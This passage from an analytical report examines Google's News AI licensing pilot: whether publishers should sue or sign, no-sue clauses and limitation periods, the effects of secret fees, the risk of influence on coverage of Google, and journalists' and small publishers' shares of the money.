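which requires a chance of at least 47 percent. With 200,000 registered articles, the award would be $150 million, and a chance of about 5 percent would be enough. Few local papers have that many registered articles or can spend $6 million before they know the result, so for most of them suing alone is not a realistic alternative.

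Delay also reduces the value of a win. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the ruling in September 2026 settled only part of the case. Ross has long since closed, so Thomson Reuters may never collect much. Google can afford to pay, but by the time a publisher wins, Google may have changed its products several times.

An injunction could give a publisher more control than any licence, because it could forbid a use. It would be most practical against AI-generated answers, since a company can remove a site from its search index much more easily than it can remove articles from a trained model. But if the company won on fair use, it would need no permission for that use, and the publisher could charge only for delivery, closed archives and other things the company couldn't get on its own. A licence signed before such a ruling would protect the publisher's income until the contract ended.

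Each ruling also affects publishers that took no part in the case. Jason Henderson, a lawyer whose views Abu-Fadel summarises, says lawsuits create public precedent while contracts set private rules. Google can now cite Penske's defeat as precedent against any other publisher that makes the same argument. If the Times won, publishers that had spent nothing on lawyers could ask for higher fees when they renewed their contracts.

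### Publishers that sign and sue

The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of* observes that publishers have mostly chosen to "sign or sue", but some do both. The Times licenses its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft, an example CJR also gives. Amazon's reported annual fee is about twice what the Times spent on AI litigation in 2024. The fee can therefore cover the lawsuit, and the Times can also show the judge that Amazon agreed to a high price.

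Some members of Google's pilot have also sued other AI companies. CNN is suing Perplexity, and Forbes was among the publishers that sued Cohere. None of the publicly named partners appears to be suing Google over AI.

The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, one of the pilot's first members, was suing OpenAI when it announced an agreement with Google, and shortly afterwards it settled the suit by signing a commercial deal with OpenAI, according to Tobitt. OpenAI may have negotiated because of the lawsuit, or because the Google agreement showed that Folha was willing to sell. The terms are not public, and the order of events alone can't show which mattered more.

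A publisher can consistently sell a right to one company and sue another for taking it. But signing a deal makes some arguments harder. Judges consider whether money would be an adequate remedy before they grant an injunction, and a licence suggests that it would. A publisher that has sold Google the right to make AI summaries will therefore have trouble persuading a judge to ban them by arguing that no amount of money could compensate it.

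### Whether pilot members have given up past claims

Neither Google nor any partner has said publicly whether joining the pilot ends a publisher's right to sue over earlier copying. The best evidence is Ponsford's report of no-sue clauses in the British contracts, but contracts elsewhere may differ.

Even a temporary promise not to sue could destroy a claim, because American copyright owners normally have only three years to sue. If an American newspaper learned on 1 March 2025 that Google had trained a model on its articles, it would have until 1 March 2028 to sue. If it then joined the pilot on 1 June 2026 and promised not to sue during a two-year contract, it could not sue until 1 June 2028, three months after the deadline. It could avoid this by insisting on a clause that pauses the deadline during the contract. The risk is smaller for British publishers, who generally have six years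 to sue.

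## Criticism of the outlets that joined

Since the October announcement, hardly anyone appears to have criticised the participating outlets by name. Katz came closest, in a column warning that CNN's payment may not bring it more control. In the same week, the News/Media Alliance challenged Meta's commercial terms. When Danielle Coffey and Paul Bannister complained to Digiday about AI licensing in January, both blamed Google.

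Rival publishers have been just as restrained. The New York Times joined SPUR, the AI licensing coalition, two days before Google's post. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, a senior executive at the Times, said she wanted protections "not unilaterally set by tech platforms" (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Her comment was about technology companies, and two of SPUR's founders, the Financial Times and the Guardian, are in Google's pilot.

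The case against the outlets rests mostly on material from before the expansion, some of it about the pilot's first months and some about deals that publishers made with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024.

### Helping to build a substitute

In May 2024, an essay in The Atlantic argued that it was "too early to get into bed with" companies that had trained models on journalism without permission. The Atlantic announced a deal with OpenAI the same month. The blog post *The Fatal Flaw in Publishers' OpenAI Deals* quotes the essay's argument approvingly.

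Ponsford made a similar charge against British publishers in August 2026. He wrote that at industry events they fume about Google and mostly agree that they must unite, but that many privately sign deals that strengthen its hold on the British market. Google's platforms attracted 36 billion page views in the UK in April, more than the next 24 biggest website publishers combined. One of his unnamed sources, who advises publishers on AI, thought Google could win the consumer AI market within two years and then stop paying publishers.

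The best reply is that Google can build the substitute without any one outlet. In *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, Leidig and Hyde report that Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, said even a relatively large archive makes up less than 1 percent of a model's training data. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told them that AI companies would rather remove an individual's work than negotiate over it. But he thought large media companies had enough material to bargain with, so this defence is stronger for Oil City News than for CNN.

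The argument is also stronger for training than for grounding. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told Leidig and Hyde that grounding may require licences from all news sources. If he is right, a big publisher that signs makes the product noticeably better, especially when it is first to report a story.

Wendalyn Nichols, a licensing specialist, argued in the same article that an AI company has no reason to renew a licence after training, because the model can't unlearn the material. Her argument is more convincing for dictionaries, which she used to work on, than for newspapers, which have new reporting to sell every day, but it does apply to archives, which a publisher can hand over only once.

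The strength of this criticism depends on the undisclosed terms. Article overviews, which few people are likely to see, are a weak substitute so far. AI Mode would be a stronger one. Buttle (2025) wrote in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* that only 5 percent of searches there end in a click to another site. If the contracts cover AI Mode, as Ponsford reports the British offers do, the partners are improving a product that sends very few readers to other sites.

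### Secret terms and the publishers who hold out

Ponsford's adviser called the offers a prisoner's dilemma. A publisher that refuses still faces competitors that take the money and what little traffic there is, so "there is no upside to saying no". Secrecy makes the choice harder, because a publisher doesn't know what Google paid its competitors, while prisoners in the textbook version know the sentence that goes with every choice.

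Suppose Google agrees to pay one publisher £600,000 a year, then offers a similar regional publisher £300,000. If the first fee were public, the regional publisher would ask for the same. If both contracts contain non-disclosure agreements, it might accept the £300,000.

Ponsford reports that the Guardian and the Financial Times earn single-figure millions a year from their deals, presumably in pounds. This appears to be the only published estimate of fees in the pilot, and Google gave no amounts when he asked. A range of one to nine million is too wide to help anyone negotiate. Both newspapers depend largely on their readers for income, so they lose less than a free site when Google sends fewer visitors, and a fee that suits them could be much too low for Reach.

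In December 2025, David Buttle, a consultant who used to work for the Financial Times, had predicted that Google would "pick off the largest players" first and let their contracts set the norm. The Reuters Institute's *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers* argued more broadly that earlier agreements might suit the two parties without benefiting the industry or society.

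An outlet could answer that secrecy gets it a better price. If Google expected every other publisher to demand whatever it paid the Financial Times, it would have good reason to offer the paper less. This is a fair defence of the paper's commercial judgement, but it does not help the publishers that hold out.

Signing with Google also doesn't prevent a publisher from working with other publishers. The Reuters Institute reports that SPUR is not a collective licensing body and that its members can make their own deals. SPUR gained more than 40 members in October, including The Economist and ITV News, well after two of its founders had signed with Google. This growth is weak evidence of unity because new members give up little by joining.

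Madhav Chinnappa, who spent 13 years at Google helping to manage its publisher partnerships, told Ponsford that individual and collective deals are "not mutually exclusive". But he said Google's deals are bad for a sustainable and varied media in the long term. He proposes that publishers block crawlers together and then sell access through a shared API.

Danish publishers have come closest to acting together. According to the Reuters Institute, almost the whole industry negotiates through one organisation, which has interim agreements with Google and other search engines over snippets. The organisation was still arguing with Google about the final price, had no deal with most of the major generative AI companies and had sued OpenAI. Danish outlets have avoided undercutting one another, but they have not received AI fees like those some publishers elsewhere already get, so a British editor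 trying to avoid redundancies might reasonably prefer to accept Google's money.

### Google's money and coverage of Google

A news organisation that takes money from Google may cover it less critically. Nobody appears to have published evidence that a pilot partner has done so.

Research on Google's earlier funding gives limited reason for concern. In *Google, the media patron* (2020), a study for Germany's Otto Brenner Foundation, Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz analysed the projects Google had funded and interviewed managers and digital journalists at German news organisations. They found no evidence that Google had directly interfered in coverage, though some of the journalists worried about self-censorship. Interviews are a poor way to detect self-censorship, because an editor may not notice it or want to admit it.

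Columbia University's Tow Center also relied on interviews for its study of platforms and publishers. CJR's *Journalism Zero* describes financial support from technology companies as inadequate, sporadic and conditional. This is evidence that publishers can't count on the money, but it doesn't show whether the money changed what they published.

The pilot would allow a better test because its members joined at different times. A researcher could compare each outlet's stories about Google before and after it signed, with outlets that never joined as a control.

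The pressure probably varies a lot between partners. Even a generous fee would be only a few percent of CNN's revenue, but smaller companies may be more exposed. Ponsford reports that national publishers and the bigger regional groups in Britain get more than £1 million a year from News Showcase, enough to pay for many reporters.

Google could also benefit from the AI deals without influencing any articles, because a publisher might drop a lawsuit or lobby less forcefully. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next described them as an attempt to "buy some friends" while regulators investigate the company. The reported no-sue clauses would directly restrict lawsuits, so outsiders would need to see the contracts to judge how the deals limit publishers.

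Telling readers about Google's payments is much simpler and doesn't require the contracts to be public. Sicurella's report on the CNN deal in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution made a similar disclosure, telling readers that Axios belongs to Cox Enterprises, which also owns the newspaper. No one appears to have published a check of whether CNN, the Financial Times and Axios disclose the payments when they cover Google.

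CNN and the Financial Times announced their deals publicly, but someone reading about Google's competition cases six months later may never have seen the announcement. Google also appears in stories unrelated to media. In September, for instance, the Atlanta paper reported that Google was helping to pay for an upgrade of Georgia Power's nuclear reactors. One sentence disclosing the deal in each such story would be enough, and it would take a partner almost no effort.

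The critics have interests too. Tobitt disclosed that Press Gazette, which published Buttle's and Ponsford's articles, joined SPUR as an associate member in October. Buttle is now SPUR's project lead.

### Whether journalists had a say or get a share

None of the named partners appears to have said that it consulted its journalists before signing or that it will pay them part of the fee. The unions don't appear to have complained publicly about the October deals, but they have complained about earlier ones.

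After The Atlantic announced its OpenAI deal, dozens of unionised staff signed a letter telling the magazine to "stop prioritizing its bottom line", according to CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. They also asked for protections in their union contract. The following month, the union at Business Insider pressed managers for details of an agreement between OpenAI and the site's parent company, Axel Springer.

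Le Monde in France has gone furthest in sharing the money. It gives its staff 25 percent of AI licensing revenue, according to *In France, AI profits go to reporters*, a newsletter from the NewsGuild, the main American journalists' union. The union asks why its own members get nothing comparable. If a newspaper earned £4 million a year from Google and had 500 journalists, Le Monde's rule would give each of them £2,000.

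American unions have won more on jobs than on licensing income. NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that the union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. In May, managers at the Texas Tribune, a pilot partner, promised in a union contract not to replace union journalists with AI, but the promise doesn't entitle those journalists to any of Google's money. The three-year agreement covers more than 54 people, according to Hoodline's *Austin-Based Tribune Staff Score Big With AI Shields And Fat Raises* (2026).

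The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon, and its union has asked for a share of licensing revenue and several other AI protections. Managers rejected or altered most of the proposals at a bargaining session in April, CJR reports.

Journalists in the EU may have a legal claim to some of the pilot's fees. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, told Leidig and Hyde that journalists are entitled to part of what publishers earn from deals under Article 15 of the EU's copyright directive. Staff at Der Spiegel and El País could be owed a share if the pilot's fees count as such earnings. Britain never adopted the article, so Reach could owe a share to its journalists in Ireland but not to those in Britain, although one agreement covers both.

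Publishers can reply that they usually own what their employees write, and that the fee helps to pay salaries. That is reasonable where the money keeps reporters in work. A month before it announced its deal, Reach proposed cutting 160 editorial jobs, and it has not said whether Google's money will save any of them.

The reply is much weaker for freelancers, because they have no salary that the fee could support. Leidig and Hyde cite a 2024 study by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, in which 93 percent of freelance journalists had never received income from platform licensing deals. Even publishers that share the money may leave freelancers out. The Scandinavian publisher Schibsted gives a share only to staff, according to Press Gazette's *Freelance journalists want control over AI using their work, survey reveals*. Laura Davison, who leads Britain's National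 Union of Journalists, called for "urgent change" on consent and payment.

A partner outlet could answer most of this criticism without revealing its fee by saying whether it asked its journalists and what percentage of it they will get.

### Small publishers

Buttle predicted that smaller publishers would be "left in the cold". When the pilot began, PPC Land similarly noted that publishers too small to get a deal would have no financial buffer against falling traffic.

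The prediction now looks too pessimistic. Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) refers to "publishers of all sizes", and the named partners include Oil City News. But many local titles belong to bigger groups, as Reach's do. Google also chose which partners to name, so the few small ones in its announcement are weak evidence of how common they are among the 400.

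Google hasn't explained how it selects participating publishers. When Ponsford asked how publishers qualify, the Google spokesperson replied only that it works with "a wide range of publishers". An independent site that wants to join can't tell whether Google considers its audience, its subject or its technical ability to deliver articles.

Google has a commercial reason to favour big groups. If negotiating a contract and connecting a publisher's systems cost $20,000, Google would lose money on a publisher whose articles were worth $5,000 to it. The partners didn't create this problem, and CNN would not get Oil City News a better offer by turning Google down.

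Ulrike Langer, who analyses AI in journalism, told Leidig and Hyde that there is little evidence that smaller publishers receive meaningful revenue, even from deals that cover thousands of outlets. But she thought local newsrooms had an advantage over the big brands, because AI companies want material they can't get from the open web, such as court records and council minutes. A newsroom has to put its archive into a form it can license before it can use that advantage.

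Small publishers have other options. Davies and Guaglione found that Google's separate AI contribution pilot has appealed more to small publishers than to large ones, though its payments are often tiny. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit with about 1,500 media members, plans to sell AI companies a single licence to all its members' work, so members wouldn't have to negotiate individually. The Guardian belongs to both the collective and Google's News AI pilot. The licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it, so small publishers can't yet use it to replace a fee from Google.
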